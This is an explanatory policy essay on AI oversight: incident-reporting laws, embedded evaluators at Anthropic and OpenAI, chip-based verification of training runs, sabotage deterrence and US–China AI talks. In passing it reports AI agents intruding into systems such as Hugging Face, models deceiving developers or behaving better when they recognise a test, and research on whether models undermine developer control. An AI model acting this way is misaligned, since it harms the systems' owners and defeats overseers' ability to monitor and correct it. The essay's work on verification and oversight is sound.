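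California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, a use few other laws cover. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

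The California law defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An intrusion like the one into the Australian Medicare portal could fall outside both definitions. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of the projected cost of one leading training run in 2026.

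New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has adopted disclosure duties too. These duties depend on the developer noticing an incident and classifying it correctly, which OpenAI was slow to do in 2026.

Lawsuits may reveal more than the reports do, because they can force a company to produce internal documents, though usually long after the events. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

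### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before release, which would have been too late to catch the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that these tests also reveal little about the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

Companies also controlled what these evaluators published. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers decided which confidential facts could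 appear in the public one.

Pressure for stronger measures grew over the summer. AI company employees called for pacing in a July letter, and in September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court.

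Anthropic was the first to put its pledge into practice. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

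Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators' access as a substitute for full publication, since some safety information would help malicious users or competitors. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't dismiss, METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

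OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November. Their terms vary a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
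- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but these terms fall short of it. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. This is a serious omission because OpenAI's staff received several warnings before the summer's Hugging Face attack and misjudged them, and an evaluator would want to see how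 they discussed those warnings.

Apollo's right to publish also has conditions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In return, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the project.

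Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but sees it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI also lets evaluators ask to speak to more employees.

Access is of limited use without enough people to examine the material. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six evaluators with four months can do much more, but the systems at the company they evaluate produce records far faster than people can read them.

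Money and business ties also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for evaluation work by the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

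Fudenberg and Koh suggested that evaluators inside companies could also shorten the delay before rivals learn of each other's progress. But the evaluators' assignments announced so far concern misbehaviour and safeguards, and none is known to require telling competitors how capable an unreleased model is.

### What an inspector would need to know

A government would be unlikely to accept evaluators chosen by the rival it wants to check. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each would want to confirm how many advanced chips the other has, what training runs it carries out, and how it uses the resulting models internally.

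Chips are the easiest to check, because only a few companies make the best ones and a large cluster needs a great deal of electricity. By counting a developer's chips, an inspector can calculate the most computation the developer could use for training in a given time. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about three times California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ for a frontier model. With only 10,000 chips, the same training run would take about two and a half years.

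The ceiling does not show what the chips were used for, since a developer may use most of its computing power to serve customers. It also becomes a poorer guide to capability as methods improve. A country can also use chips in other countries. A Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, which new American rules restrict. An inspector who counted only the chips in China would miss the ones rented abroad.

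In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for checking training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a compact record of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a full account of its training runs, and inspectors would compare records from a random sample of chips with that account. Inspectors could also repeat short stretches of training on a trusted computer to test whether the account was genuine.

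Sampling makes this practical. If a developer hides a forbidden run on 1% of its declared chips, inspectors who examine 300 random chips have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the run uses 0.1% of the chips, they need to examine about ten times as many. But sampling can't cover chips the developer never declared, so Shavit's system also needs a register that tracks each chip from the factory.

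Internal use of AI models is the hardest to check from outside, because a finished model can speed up AI research without a large new training run. Inspectors would need to see access logs and records of how much computing power researchers use, and to talk to staff.

| What the inspector wants to know | Possible evidence | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a country has | Sales and customs records, counts on site, electricity use | Largely, though smuggled and home-made chips may escape |
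| Whether it has hidden a large data centre | Satellite images, power supply, spies, whistleblowers | Largely for one giant site, less so for many small ones |
| Whether a training run breaks a limit | Electricity and network patterns; records stored on chips | Rough signs only; tamper-proof records need more development |
| How capable an unreleased model is | Tests by trusted evaluators | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
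| How the developer uses it | Access logs, computing accounts, staff interviews | Yes, inside a cooperating company; untried between rival states |

Chipmakers would have to build the record-keeping into their products and protect it from tampering by a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Inspectors would also have to check model weights without being able to copy them. They could run the checks on a computer that both sides have examined and that outputs only a yes or no, but neither side has reason to trust a computer the other built.

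### Building the tools together

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting the tests to 150 kilotons, but the US did not ratify it, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens shows the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance, which did not require letting foreigners near the bomb.

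In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries tried both methods on each other's territory. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The governments agreed on detailed inspection rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The rules let the host use equipment to stop the visitors' cables from picking up signals about the weapon's design.

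The rivals did not need to trust each other before the experiment, because each brought its own instruments and could compare the results with what it knew about its own bomb. A similar experiment in AI could start with two data centres running ordinary, unimportant models. Each side would try to detect an undeclared training run planted by the other, and the host's security staff would try to extract secrets from the inspection equipment.

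The comparison has limits. The scientists in 1988 had to measure one number for an event that lasted a fraction of a second, whereas AI inspectors would have to follow months of changing work on equipment that also serves customers. A limit on computing power might also need revising every year. Political conditions in 1988 were unusually good, because Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed to eliminate a class of missiles.

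### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect rivals to restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would make the bid.

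This arrangement needs visibility as much as a treaty does, because a threat of attack does not deter a rival who expects to stay hidden, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to specific acts, and suggest that AI systems might one day inspect projects without revealing the projects' secrets.

The danger is that a state will misread what it sees. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is making a bid for dominance. It detects a warning sign, such as a sudden shift of computing power to research, which appears in 80% of real bids but also in 10% of innocent cases. The chance of a real bid rises only to about 30%, so an attack in response would be a mistake about seven times in ten. If inspections ruled out most innocent explanations, so that only 1% of innocent cases still looked suspicious,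 the chance of a real bid would be about 81%.

Even accurate information may not show when a bid begins. Companies already use AI to speed up the development of new models, and they may automate a little more each month without crossing an obvious threshold. An accident could also look like a deliberate attack. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a military network, the victim might retaliate.

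Inspections could also help a rival plan an attack, a problem that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. Agreed rules could let the inspected side withhold some details, such as the layout of a site's power supply, but inspectors can't count the chips in a building without learning where it is.

### Can a leader prove its good intentions?

A laggard may fear how the leader will use its lead more than the lead itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leader could show that it will not abuse its advantage. A promise is not enough, because a state planning to dominate others would make the same one. The leader has to do something that such a state would be reluctant to do, like putting part of its computing power in countries that could switch it off, or letting foreign inspectors confirm that its most capable models are not running military systems.

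These measures can show what a leader is doing now, but they are much weaker evidence of what it will do later. A new president could expel the inspectors, and a developer could take a model that refuses orders to attack and retrain it to obey them. A laggard would therefore want measures that take a long time to reverse, so that it could respond if the leader changed its mind, but the leader might refuse them for the same reason.

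### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have started with a much smaller measure, an alert channel for AI incidents. Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The talks left out chip export controls. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would trigger an alert or what it would contain.

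Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to systems in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. In the United States, such reporting is still mostly left to the states, and California's reports go to a state office that has no line of communication with Beijing. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told VOA he expected the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

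In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

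According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese version, in which Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because an inspector would have to establish whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

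Trump's wider position is unclear. He said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), but at the same summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The leaders' next occasion to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). A White House official said in the summer that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). An alert channel between two governments fits that policy, but an international inspectorate would not.

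### Leaks, cartels and gamed reports

Safety research can make AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as a way to make them follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn them into successful products. Publishing can also help people do harm. Detailed test results that explain how a model helped with a biological weapon are useful to someone who wants to build one, and attackers can use a description of a company's monitoring to evade it.

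Competition law makes it harder for companies to cooperate. American and European law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement, whatever its purpose. Even exchanging release plans could be risky. The industry coordination in Amodei's second step may therefore need a legal exemption, or a government that sets the pace itself. Companies face less legal risk when they share methods for finding faults, or report to an independent body that does not pass on their commercial plans.

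Developers can also game disclosure by choosing flattering tests, training a model to do well on them, or classifying an embarrassing incident as minor. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Evaluators can counter some of this if they can choose the tests, examine records from ordinary internal use, and tell the public what they were not allowed to see.

The risk of sharing depends heavily on the type of safety work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), assesses whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols are suitable subjects. Common formats for incident reports and agreed test procedures belong in this group. Research on training methods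 is riskier, because a better way to make a model obey may also make it more useful to an army.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misuse and troubling behaviour without exchanging weights. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that it compared notes because no single team could think of all the useful tests. Rival governments could do the same with models already on sale, and would learn how the other side looks for faults without needing access to any secret system.
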